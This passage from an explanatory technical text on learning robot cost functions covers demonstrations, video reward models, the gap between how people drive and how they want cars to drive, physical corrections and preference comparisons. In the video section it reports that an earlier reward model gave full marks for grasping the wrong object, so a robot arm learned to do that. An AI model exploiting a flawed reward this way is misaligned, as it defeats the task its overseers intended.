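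- *Features that never vary.* If no laptop is on the table, nearness to the laptop is zero on every path. Demonstrated and expected values are equal, the gradient for that weight is zero, and the weight stays wherever the designer set it. If the laptop always stands at the table's edge, the data can't separate a dislike of the laptop from a dislike of the edge.

The last kind is the most dangerous for a working robot, because the fit looks perfect and the error appears only when somebody opens a laptop. By contrast, the robot can learn from a feature that could have varied but stayed constant in the demonstrations. A person who keeps the cup level on every trip, when they could have tilted it, has given strong evidence about tilt.

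More varied demonstrations narrow the set. In the example, one trip with the chair in place would distinguish (1, 0.5) from (1, 1.5). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, when people choose noisily, demonstrations can resolve the ambiguity if they come from sufficiently different environments, or from people who have the same reward but discount the future at two different rates. The second condition is harder to arrange. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) explains in general terms why combining kinds of evidence helps. Two rewards that are indistinguishable with one kind of evidence may be distinguishable with another.

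Assumptions such as the priors and penalties above also narrow the set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations, even when those assumptions are false. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) is part of a line of work that estimates the entire set and postpones choosing one reward from it. This helps a robot identify where the compatible rewards favor different actions. It can then take a path that is acceptable under all of them, or ask for a demonstration of the neglected feature.

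### Where the features come from

Engineers wrote the first feature lists by hand. Finn and colleagues mention a table-tennis system whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. Hand-made features are easy to inspect, and a few demonstrations can be enough to learn their weights, but an engineer can leave out a feature that matters.

A neural network can learn its own features from the raw state, and some tasks need this. In the pouring experiment, the robot never succeeded with a cost function that didn't use a network. But in a simulated peg-insertion task, Finn and colleagues fitted networks with about 16,000 parameters to between 20 and 32 demonstrations, so many different costs could fit by accident. They added two penalties to limit this. One penalizes sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory, and the other penalizes costs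 that don't fall steadily during each demonstration. Even with these penalties, learning a cost directly from image pixels failed because too many costs fit the demonstrations.

The newer source of features is a language model. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) treats a feature list extracted from a task description as an ordinary alternative to a hand-written or learned one. In an experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model was asked to write a reward for a simulated walking robot. It picked the three right quantities: forward speed, uprightness and torso height. But it combined them so badly that the reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and favoured standing still. The experiment deliberately used a single prompt and no revisions, so it doesn't show the best a language model can do. Still, it suggests using the language model to propose features and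 demonstrations to set their weights.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly uses people's spoken or written corrections to revise the feature list and their demonstrations to fit the preferences. *Masked IRL* (2025) starts from a fixed list of features, such as distance from a laptop and the orientation of a mug, and uses language to pick out the ones that matter.

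### Rewards learned from video

Since 2025, much of the work has moved from fitting a few weights for one task to training a single large model that scores how well any task is going from video. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) trained such a model on more than 3,400 hours of video from real robots, simulations and cameras worn by people, covering over 350 everyday tasks. The model combines several camera views because a gripper often hides the contact that determines whether a step has worked.

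Most of these models learn to estimate progress. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the score rises evenly from 0 to 1. These labels require no manual annotation, but they make sense only for successes. If a robot drops a cup halfway through the task, the frames that follow have no obvious score. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model both to estimate progress from successful demonstrations and to judge which of two videos shows the task done better, which doesn't require a score for the failure. Some of the failures are real, and others are successful videos partly played backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. The full dataset has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people.

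The comparisons made a large difference. Liang and colleagues checked whether the model's final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts correctly, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons gave 0.54, and including the failed attempts gave 0.64. They then let a real arm practise with the model's scores as its reward. Its success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% when it used RoboReward, an earlier reward model. RoboReward had often given full marks for picking up the wrong object, so the arm learned to do that.

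Other groups have addressed the same weakness in different ways. *DenseReward* (2026) generates failures in simulation for its model to learn from. Its average error in predicting progress was 0.081, compared with about 0.29 for general-purpose vision-language models. *Dream2Reward* (2026) uses only successful demonstrations. It predicts how the scene should change next and lowers the robot's score if the actual change goes the wrong way, goes too far or doesn't happen. This catches wrong moves that leave the scene looking nearly finished. *Yuheng* (2026) measures progress by comparing the video with reference images of the task's main stages instead of using elapsed time.

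These models are good at detecting whether a task is getting done, which is the part of the objective that most people share. They are much less informative about one person's preferences. The t/T rule, for example, gives exactly the same labels to a successful trip over the laptop and a successful trip around it. A builder could use the progress score as one feature alongside closeness to the laptop, but the relative weight of the two would still have to come from the person at the table.

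## Telling apart how people act and how they want the robot to act

A cost function fitted to how a person carries coffee predicts how they will carry the next cup. It shows how the robot should carry a cup only if people hold the robot to the same standard as themselves.

Nothing in the recordings supports that assumption. To see what is missing, write θ_own for the weights behind the person's own movements and θ_wish for the weights the person would like the robot to use. Then:

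P(θ_wish | ξ) = Σ P(θ_wish | θ_own) × P(θ_own | ξ)

The formula sums over the candidates for θ_own and assumes that the person's movements ξ are evidence about θ_wish only through θ_own. Fitting a cost function to demonstrations gives P(θ_own | ξ). The other factor, P(θ_wish | θ_own), describes how people with given habits want a robot to behave. A designer can learn it only from people who have said or shown what they want from a robot. Copying the partner is the special case in which θ_wish always equals θ_own.

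In the earlier example of careful and brisk carriers, again with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, suppose the partner carries a cup straight over the laptop. The probability that they are brisk rises to 0.86, so a robot that copies them would carry its own cup over the laptop too. But if 90% of careful carriers and 70% of brisk ones want a robot to go round (these percentages are invented), the probability that this partner wants the robot to go round is 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.7, or about 0.73. The robot should therefore go round the laptop, even though it should expect the person to go over it.

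### How people drive and how they want to be driven

The best measurements of this gap come from studies of driving. In early work on learning driving styles from demonstrations, researchers assumed that people want a car to drive as aggressively or cautiously as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students, most aged 18 to 24.

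In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The route contained 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and turning at traffic lights. The participants later returned as passengers and rode through some of the same tasks, combined into four tests. The cars had four driving styles: the participant's own recorded driving, an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's driving. Nobody told the participants that one of the styles was their own.

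In pilot runs, people recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as a stiff brake that had made them stop early. To prevent this, the experimenters adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed some of the sideways wobble out of the recordings.

After each ride, the passengers rated the car on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The experimenters also computed a defensiveness score for each driving style from logged behaviour, such as the distance to the car in front, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in a turn.

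The participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one test, but that count alone is weak evidence, because someone choosing among four cars at random would almost certainly do the same. The direction of the difference is better evidence. It was significant in two of the four tests: changing lanes while another car approached fast, and stopping at a light before a left turn. In a simpler lane change, participants on average preferred a less defensive style than their own. Several had left more room than the defensive car did but still preferred that car. One of them said that the recording of their own driving left more room than they would have.

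That remark fits the study's other main result. On each test, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness scores of the preferred style and the supposed own style correlated at 0.86. But 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving, and their supposed and actual styles correlated at only 0.40. So people who tell a designer that the car should drive like them may dislike the result.

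The study was small, and its statistical test treated roughly 60 choices by 15 people as independent, which makes the p-value look stronger than it is. The simulator did not move, so speed may have felt different than it does on a road. Participants rated only four styles, so the ratings show which of the four was best but not what each person would ideally have wanted.

A survey at Florida Atlantic University included far more people but did not put any of them in a car. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 respondents about their own speed, lane changes, following distance and similar habits, then about how a self-driving car should drive. They scored each answer as 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive, then averaged six questions about the respondent's driving and six about the car's. The mean was 0.48 for the respondents'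 own driving and 0.38 for the car they wanted. Women averaged 0.47 for their own driving and 0.34 for the car, while men averaged 0.50 and 0.44.

Among people who said they trusted or somewhat trusted self-driving cars, the two scores did not differ significantly. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do. This conclusion is too strong, because a real difference can easily go undetected in a smaller group. Still, the result suggests that part of the gap comes from distrust of the technology and might shrink with experience.

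The simulator study and the survey both found that people want a more cautious car than their own driving would suggest. The survey's respondents knowingly asked for something calmer than their own habits, while the passengers in the simulator thought the driving style they chose was their own. This difference may come from the questions, since it is easier to admit to driving above the speed limit than to recognise one's own lane change from the passenger seat.

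Later studies mostly support the shift towards caution. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove on a motorway in a moving simulator built around a VW Golf, then tuned an automated car with on-screen settings. The tuned car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept longer gaps and stayed closer to the middle of the lane. Participants could not set lane position, though, so the better centring probably came from the automated controller and is weak evidence of what they wanted. Some of the smoothness may also have come from the controller. Speed and following distance are better evidence because participants could influence them.

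*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found in a simulator study that only some people preferred a car that drives the way they do. Most preferred a passive style that adapts to oncoming traffic.

The main evidence on the other side comes from a study on a motorway near Stuttgart. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023), 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove a car themselves and later rode in an automated car that drove defensively. Very defensive to moderate drivers, whose own style resembled the car's, found it significantly more comfortable than more aggressive drivers did, although both groups thought it equally safe. Resemblance therefore seems to matter for comfort, but the car had only one style, so it remains unclear whether the aggressive drivers would have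 preferred their own style or something in between. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper also had mixed results. In one, people preferred their own recorded style, and in another they wanted more caution in everything except lane changes.

Halfway along the route, they asked each driver to stop driving normally and show how an automated car should drive. Robots could use this method to get two sets of demonstrations from one person, one for θ_own and one for θ_wish. It works only if people can perform the style they want from the car, but Basu and colleagues doubt that they can.

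The gap between how people drive and how they want a car to drive them varies with the person and the manoeuvre, so making the car more cautious by a fixed amount would be too crude. *MAVERIC* (2023) instead learns a person's driving style and lets the car drive more or less aggressively relative to it. The person's demonstrations provide a starting point, and the passenger has to indicate how much to adjust it. A similar gap is plausible for someone beside a robot arm, because they have also given up control of something that could hurt them, but these studies don't show how large it would be.

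### Predicting a partner's reach

To predict where a person's hand will go, a robot should learn the person's own cost function. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016) learned one for people working side by side in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*. Ten pairs stood at a table and put coloured balls on pegs, each person following a set order, while eight cameras tracked markers on their bodies. Each pair did this six times. The fixed order kept people from switching targets in mid-reach, so the data show only how people move once they have chosen a target.

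The cost function weighs three kinds of feature:

- the 16 distances between one person's wrist, elbow, shoulder and pelvis and the other person's;
- the smoothness of the movement, including its acceleration and its jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes;
- the distance from a comfortable resting posture.

To fit the weights, the algorithm generates smooth variations of each recorded reach, discards those that collide with something, and adjusts the weights until the recorded reach scores better than the remaining variations. The recorded reach only has to be better than similar reaches, so the method suits a body model with 23 joint movements, for which nobody can compute the best reach overall.

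To forecast a person's reach, a planner searches for a low-penalty movement from their current posture to the target. It can also *replan* by planning a reach as if the other person were still, advancing a short way along it, and planning again with the other person's new position. The planner leaves the final posture free because the target peg may be known when the elbow's final position is not.

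Mainprice and colleagues compared the learned weights with two hand-tuned costs: a "conservative" one that weighted acceleration and all the distances between the two people equally, and an "aggressive" one that counted only acceleration. The table gives the average mismatch between actual reaches and those predicted with replanning. Lower values are better, and values are comparable only within a column.

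| Test | Cost function | Hand | Joints of arm and torso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reaches to one target area, each predicted from the other six | Conservative | 20.7 | 77.1 |
| | Aggressive | 18.3 | 70.1 |
| | Learned | 15.5 | 61.7 |
| 20 reaches to several target areas | Conservative | 14.4 | 55.3 |
| | Aggressive | 10.4 | 40.3 |
| | Learned | 9.5 | 46.4 |

The learned cost predicted the hand's movement most accurately in both tests. On the larger set, the aggressive cost predicted the rest of the body better, probably because these reaches were shorter and an almost direct movement was a good guess. The ranking was the same without replanning.

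Replanning made little difference to ordinary reaches. On one reach where the partner's arm got badly in the way, it cut the mismatch from 52.8 to 44.9 for the hand and from 49.2 to 36.2 for the joints, partly because a plan made only once collided with the partner's arm. The researchers picked that reach to illustrate the effect, so it shows that replanning can help, but not how often.

They also tried a statistical recogniser that matched the beginning of a reach to typical past movements. Even when it was given the first 30% of the reach, its mismatch for the hand was 21.8, compared with 9.7 for the learned cost without replanning. The comparison favours the learned cost, because the planner was given the target and the recogniser had to infer it.

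The more demanding test replaced one of the people with a PR2 robot that moved back and forth in straight lines chosen to obstruct the workspace. The weights were still those learned from the pairs of people, with the robot's joints used in place of the human partner's. Across 2,120 reaches by 15 people, the learned cost gave better predictions than both hand-tuned costs in each of eight runs. Predictions were worst in the first run, when people hesitated, because the planner assumes that a hand keeps moving towards its target.

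Such a cost function should be used only to predict people's movements. In the fitted weights, acceleration and jerk mattered a great deal, while the distance between the two people's wrists had no influence. That is a sensible description of two people packing a box side by side, since their hands constantly come close. But a robot that planned with the same weights would do nothing to keep its gripper away from a person's wrist. Mainprice and colleagues intended the forecast as an input to the robot's planner, which would need its own cost for coming close to the predicted hand.

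### Learning a partner's goals and preferences at once

When a person and a robot carry an object together, the robot must predict and plan at every step. van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024) built a system for this in *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*. They tested it on moving a clothes hanger between three supports: a low peg and two places on a higher rail. By "intention" they mean the goal, which here is the support where the person wants to hang the hanger. The "preference" is the route, such as whether to move sideways, go down or turn the hanger first.

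The person and the robot have separate reward functions. The person's reward is a weighted sum of 26 features that describe where the hanger is and how it is turned, relative to the goal and the other supports, and the robot learns the weights. The designers set the robot's reward, which stays fixed. The robot loses 1 point for a move that the person counteracts or that achieves nothing, and a smaller amount, 0.33 in the hanger task, for standing by when it could have helped.

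One round of learning goes like this:

1. The robot plans a policy for each possible goal, using its current prediction of what the person would do if that were the goal.
2. After each action by the person, the robot updates its belief about the goal with Bayes' rule. It allows a 5% chance at each step that the person has changed their mind.
3. The robot scores its possible actions under each goal and averages the scores according to its belief. It usually picks the best, with a little exploration among actions that are nearly as good.
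4. When the person hangs up the hanger, the goal becomes known. The robot removes any loops from the recorded path, on the assumption that they came from misunderstandings, and adjusts the person's weights by one step of the maximum-entropy method.
5. It works out how a person with the new weights would act, taking the robot's latest policy into account, and returns to the first step.

The robot's penalties determine when it takes the initiative. If it looks only one move ahead, and the penalty is 0 for a correct move, 1 for a wrong move and 0.33 for waiting, it should move only when its probability of being right is above 0.67. When the person is equally likely to be heading for either of two supports, that probability is 0.50, so the robot waits for the person to show which one. If the penalty for waiting were 0.50, the robot would be indifferent between waiting and guessing. In simulations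 of a similar task with a wheel, the robot learned to wait only at the point where the person revealed the goal when the penalty for waiting was low, and to guess there when it was high.

The robot learned quickly when its simulated partner acted consistently, and its performance settled within four to eight trips. In the user study, 24 people aged 19 to 77 each made nine trips with the learning robot and nine with an *imitator*, which repeated what the person had done on their last trip from the same support. Each set of nine trips took between two and a half and four minutes. Participants chose their own routes, and they used nine different ones in total.

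The learning robot generally made more correct moves than the imitator and no more wrong ones. The imitator did better on the one trip that exactly repeated an earlier journey, where copying is the ideal strategy. Participants found the task easier with the learning robot (p = 0.006) and felt it did more to help them go where they wanted (p = 0.007). They also rated it higher on understanding their preferences and on trust, with p-values just above 0.03. These last two results are weak because the researchers ran one-sided tests on twelve questions.

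A third comparison matters more for the choice between one reward function and two. Van der Spaa and colleagues computed what a robot with a single reward function would have done. This robot adopted the person's learned reward as its own and assumed that both partners always make matching moves. It chose fewer correct moves than the two-reward system on most trips and at least as many wrong ones. But it never worked with the participants directly, and it guessed the goal more crudely, so the separate reward functions may account for only part of the gap.

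The learning robot did not reduce physical effort. The total force between person and robot over a trip tended to rise when the robot was more active, whether or not its moves were correct. People found its straight-line paths unnatural, and several seemed to want it to go faster. Neither reward function included these preferences. The person's reward covered where the hanger should go, and the robot's covered whether it was opposed or idle. The system therefore learned how people wanted the hanger to move without learning how they wanted the robot to pull it.

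The method's assumptions also limit where a builder could use it. The robot must know the list of possible goals, and the object can move only between a small set of points. When participants turned back halfway, the robot handled the change during the trip but learned incorrectly from it afterwards, because it labelled the entire path with the final goal.

### Sorting partners into types

Nine trips may be too many for a worker who joins a line for one shift. In an older approach, the robot learns a few typical sets of preferences in advance, then works out which one a newcomer has. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, define a person's *type*, which is hidden from the robot, as their preference for what the robot does. They point out that earlier planners of this kind used the hidden variable to represent the person's own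 intended actions.

The approach depends on *joint-action demonstrations*, which record a person's actions together with the robot actions that the person wants. In the full experiment in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), an industrial robot held a box while a person brushed one side of it, as if refinishing the surface. Fifteen people gave demonstrations by specifying both their own actions and the robot's. Their preferences were about where the robot should hold the box and how it should tilt it.

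An algorithm then sorted the demonstrations into types, using a table for each type of how often one action followed another. It started with random tables, assigned each demonstration to the table that made it most probable, and recomputed each table from the demonstrations assigned to it. It repeated these last two steps until no assignments changed. It found four types, which differed in whether the box went left or right and whether the robot tilted and lowered it. For each type, the system fitted a reward function with Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method.

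With a new partner, the robot tracks the person's hand to update its belief about their type, while a planner chooses actions that account for the remaining uncertainty. Hand movements are useful evidence because the joint demonstrations record which movements go with which wishes. These demonstrations provide the factor P(θ_wish | θ_own), which is missing from recordings of the person alone.

The researchers tested this on 36 new people and analysed data from 30. Each person worked with the robot in three ways: directing it by voice, letting it use rewards that an expert had written for four types of people, and letting it use the types an algorithm had learned. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions in both automatic versions than when they directed it by voice (p < 0.01). They also rated the robot as more responsive with the learned types than with the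 expert's rewards (p = 0.01). This may be because the expert had grouped people by where they ended up standing, while the algorithm used their whole sequence of actions.

Learned types did not save a significant amount of time overall. The average time was 103 seconds with learned types, 111 with the expert's rewards and 107 with voice control. The standard deviations were 8, 9 and 33 seconds, so the steadier times came from automation and owed little to learning. The fastest method depended on where the person had to stand. Voice control was faster at one position, where a few obvious commands put the box in the right place, but learned types were faster at two others, where people struggled to work out how the box should turn.

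Several participants said they would rather stay in charge, and those who were quick at directing the robot tended to like doing so more. This is also a preference about the robot's behaviour, but none of the four types could represent it. Nor could they represent someone who wants the box in a fifth position, since the robot can only assign each person to one of the four types. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest starting with a type and then refining it for the individual. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a more recent system, M2HRI, that keeps a long-term memory of its user for a similar purpose.

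### One cost function or two

Whether a builder needs a second cost function depends mainly on what the robot does with the first.

| Situation | Cost functions | Data that identify them |
|---|---|---|
| The robot only has to keep clear of the person | A learned one for the person's movements, and a designed one for the robot's safety and efficiency | Recordings of people doing the task beside a moving partner |
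| The robot takes over a job, and people judge it by the result they would have produced | One may serve for both | Demonstrations in varied scenes, and ratings of the robot to confirm that people want a copy |
| The robot does something that people also do, but they feel its speed, closeness or risk differently when they are not in control | Two | Ordinary demonstrations for the forecast, and ratings, chosen settings or "show me how the robot should do it" demonstrations for the plan |
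| Person and robot move one object together | Two, with a shared preference for the object's path | Joint trips for the path, and reactions to the robot for its speed, force and initiative |
| Partners change often and their wishes fall into a few patterns | One for each type, plus a model of how each type behaves | Joint demonstrations that include the robot actions people want |

Using a single cost function for both the person and the robot can be right for some features and wrong for others. Someone who always keeps a cup level probably wants the robot to keep it level too, because the coffee spills whoever is carrying it. But a robot arm passing close to their face might alarm them, even though their own hand doesn't. It is reasonable to copy the weights for features that describe the result, and to measure again the weights for features that describe what it is like to work beside the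 robot.

A builder who isn't sure whether one cost function can both predict people and control the robot can run a version of the driving experiment. The builder fits the weights to people's own movements, has the robot act on them, and adds a few alternatives that are slower, keep further away or take less initiative. Participants then rate each version without knowing which one copies them. If the copy does about as well as the best alternative, one cost function is enough for that task. If it doesn't, the builder needs data on how people react to what the robot does, because more recordings of people working on their own will only improve predictions of how people act.

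## Updating the cost function from corrections and comparisons

The most direct way to react to a robot while it works is to take hold of it. If the arm is carrying the coffee towards the laptop, the person beside it can push the arm away. Many arms that work near people use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. The person can safely move the arm aside, but when they let go, the controller pulls it back to that path and it continues carrying the coffee towards the laptop.

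Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that this response discards information. The robot chose its path because that path was best under its cost function, so if someone deliberately pushes the arm off it, the cost function is probably wrong. A push is also a reaction to the robot, which recordings of people working alone can't capture.

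A robot that treats pushes as disturbances in effect assumes that every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, so it learns nothing from them. Bajcsy and colleagues instead use the noisy-rational model, in which a push is more likely if it leads to low-cost behaviour. They also include a cost for the person's effort, since people would rather not push.

### From a push to new weights

Working out the ideal response would mean planning over every possible set of weights and everything the person might do next, which takes far too long while somebody is holding the arm. Losey and colleagues therefore keep only the most probable weights, and the robot plans as if it had nothing more to learn. It never moves just to see how the person reacts. Each push then leads to four steps:

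1. *Estimate the intended path.* The robot bends its planned path ξ_R in the direction of the push to get ξ_H, the path the person presumably wanted.
2. *Compare the features.* It calculates the feature totals f for both paths and takes the difference.
3. *Shift the weights.* It lowers the weight of any feature that the push increased and raises the weight of any feature that the push reduced.
4. *Replan.* It finds the lowest-cost path under the new weights and follows that path until the next push.

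The formula for the first step is ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H, where U_H contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times, μ sets the size of the bend, and the matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours. Without A, the push would move only one point. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues used, a push that moves the midpoint by 8 centimetres moves the points halfway to each end by 4 centimetres and leaves the ends where they were.

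The weight update, written for costs, is:

θ′ = θ − α [f(ξ_H) − f(ξ_R)]

It follows from the noisy-rational model. The probability that a person with weights θ intends ξ_H has the same troublesome normalising sum as before, over all possible paths. Losey and colleagues approximate the sum from the planned path alone, which gives:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ≈ exp(−θ · [f(ξ_H) − f(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The λ term represents the person's effort and does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the maximisation. After adding a bell-shaped prior with variance α around the old weights θ₀ and taking the logarithm, the quantity to maximise is −θ · [f(ξ_H) − f(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/2α. Setting its gradient to zero gives the update. The update has the same form as a step of the maximum-entropy method, but it uses the planned path in place of the average over all paths, which makes it fast enough to use during a task.

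In the three-path example, the robot starts with weights of (2, 0) on length and nearness to the laptop and plans path A, straight over the laptop. The person pushes it to path B, which goes around the laptop. Length rises from 1.0 to 1.3 and nearness falls from 1.0 to 0.3, a difference of (0.3, −0.7). With a step size α of 1, the weights become (1.7, 0.7). Path A now costs 2.40 and path B costs 2.42, so the robot still goes over the laptop and the person has to push again. The second push moves the weights to (1.4, 1.4), and the robot chooses B.

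A robot could follow the bent path without updating its weights. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the robot had to avoid a laptop. The robot that updated its weights learned to do this after four corrections. The robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person, because each push changed the path only locally. Learned weights also apply to other objects in the scene, so a robot that someone has pushed away from one obstacle will keep further from the next.

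How easily the robot's arm yields to a push also matters. Losey and colleagues replan the whole path from its starting point, because if the plan always began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist, and the person could not feel whether the robot had learned from the correction.

### What happened when people pushed

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The arm started each task with a fault: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or took it over a laptop. Participants did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control. Learning reduced the total force people applied, the time they spent pushing, and the cost of the resulting movement (p < 0.0001 for each).

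The survey used seven-point scales, on which higher scores are better:

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Little effort needed to correct it | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences are large and significant, but the last is not (p = 0.82). One participant said the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard push. People could tell the robot had changed its plan, but not always what it had inferred.

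The experimenters chose the objective for each task and showed participants the movement to aim for. This made the results measurable, but the study tested whether people can teach a robot an assigned objective, not whether the robot can infer what they privately want. Each task also had only one feature to correct besides the speed of the movement, so the robot was unlikely to misidentify which one the person meant.

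### Updating one feature at a time

In the three-path example, the weight on length fell from 2 to 1.4, although the person may have no objection to short paths. They accepted a longer path only because it went around the laptop. This does little harm with two features, because weights of (1.4, 1.4) produce the same choices as (2, 2). But if the cost function also includes tilt, the update makes length less important relative to tilt, which the person didn't ask for.

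Accidental changes are worse. Someone who pushes the arm sideways may also tilt the cup. The update then lowers the weight on tilt, as if the person had wanted the cup tilted. The person has to notice the mistake and push again to undo it.

As a remedy, Losey and colleagues describe changing only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. The idea first appeared in a 2018 paper on learning "one feature at a time", which CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) announced. In the example, nearness changed by 0.7 and length by 0.3, so the weights go from (2, 0) to (2, 0.7) and then to (2, 1.4). The robot again switches to B after the second push, and the weight on length stays at 2.

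For this rule to work, the person must intend to change only one feature at a time, though they can correct a different one with the next push. The largest change must also be the intended one. If an accidental tilt is bigger than the intended sideways movement, the robot updates the wrong weight. Finally, the features must be on comparable scales. If the engineer measured length in units a third as large, the change in length would be 0.9. The robot would then lower only the weight on length, leave the laptop weight at zero, and keep going over the laptop.

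The rule also ignores the side effects of any sensible detour. Losey and colleagues start from a more accurate version, which accounts for how all the features of the best path would change if one weight changed. Under that version, the robot would predict that a higher laptop weight produces a longer path. But these changes are hard to compute in real time, so the researchers assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature.

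Which rule is better depends on the next scene. If a chair lengthens path B to 1.6, as in the earlier example, the robot takes the wide detour C with weights (1.4, 1.4) and goes straight over the laptop with weights (2, 1.4). A person who cares equally about length and nearness would want the detour, so for that person updating everything at once happened to give the better answer.

The experimental results are also mixed. When a simulated person kept accidentally pulling the cup towards their body, the robot needed corrections during an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every weight and 3.56 if it updated only one. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules behaved identically.

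Losey and colleagues then had 12 people correct a real arm. In one task only its height above the table was wrong, and in the other both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong. Updating one feature at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones when both features were wrong (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, it protected the cup's angle from accidental changes but learned the height less accurately than the other rule (p < 0.001). In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people said they had less to undo. It did not significantly reduce how hard or how long they pushed. I would therefore use the one-feature rule when several things are likely to be wrong and people tend to disturb one while fixing another, but I would not expect it to save much work.

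Both rules treat every push as separate evidence. If the robot counted one long push as three, the weights in the example would go past (1.4, 1.4) to (1.1, 2.1), and the robot would overshoot B and take the wide detour. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead has the robot reason about how successive corrections are connected.

The update also can't capture preferences about timing, because the bent path shows where the arm should go but not how fast. Avaei (2021), in *Learning Human Preferences for Motion Planning in Robotic Manipulation*, uses the same update but replaces the estimated path with a full demonstration, which the person gives after watching the robot's attempt. The robot learns separate weights for path and speed, and can distinguish speed near an obstacle from speed elsewhere. This takes more work from the person, but the robot no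 longer has to estimate the intended path from a shove. It can also apply what it has learned when the start, goal or obstacle moves.

### Choosing between two trajectories

Not everyone can push a robot arm, and a passenger has nothing to push. A robot can instead show two trajectories and ask which is better. Under the noisy-rational model, the probability of choosing the first is:

P(ξ₁ over ξ₂ | θ) = exp(−β C(ξ₁; θ)) / [exp(−β C(ξ₁; θ)) + exp(−β C(ξ₂; θ))]

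The person chooses between two trajectories that the robot knows, so the model doesn't need to sum over all possible trajectories. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between their costs. If the costs are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory.

Suppose that the robot again starts with a probability of 0.50 for each of (2, 0) and (2, 2). Its new probability that the laptop matters depends on the pair it shows and the person's answer:

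| Pair | Person picks the path further from the laptop | Person picks the nearer path |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| A and C | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Choosing B over A raises the probability to 0.66, compared with 0.60 for a demonstration of B. The demonstration is weaker here because it also shows that the person did not choose C, the path furthest from the laptop. In general, though, a comparison provides very little information, because the person has to watch two movements to give at most one yes-or-no answer.

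The choice of pair therefore matters a great deal. Jeon and colleagues trace a line of work in which the robot chooses its own pairs, and eventually constructs them from scratch. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the second step. The robot keeps a sample of possible weights and calculates how much of it each answer to a given pair would rule out. It then searches for the pair for which the smaller of these two amounts is largest, so that it learns something whichever answer the person gives. In the example, this rule picks A and B, whereas maximising information gain, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty, would pick A and C.

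A demonstration contains a lot of information, but it may be clumsy because people find it difficult to steer an arm with many joints. Comparisons are easy to answer, but the robot needs many of them if it starts with no idea of the task. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use demonstrations to form a rough belief about the objective and comparisons to refine it. In one of their examples, an arm avoided the obstacle but failed to complete the task because it had only part of the objective right. A person shown this movement beside one that completes the task can easily pick the better one, whereas another clumsy demonstration might repeat the fault. In their user study, people rated a robot that learned from both kinds of evidence as more successful than one that learned only from demonstrations.

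### Every signal as a choice

Pushes, demonstrations and answers can all update the same belief if the robot treats each as a choice from a set of options, which Jeon and colleagues call *reward-rational choice*. If the person chooses option c from the set 𝒞, and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that the option stands for, then:

P(c | θ, 𝒞) = exp(−β C(ψ(c); θ)) / Σ exp(−β C(ψ(c′); θ))

The sum runs over every option c′ in 𝒞. When an option could stand for several behaviours, as an instruction often does, the formula uses their average cost.

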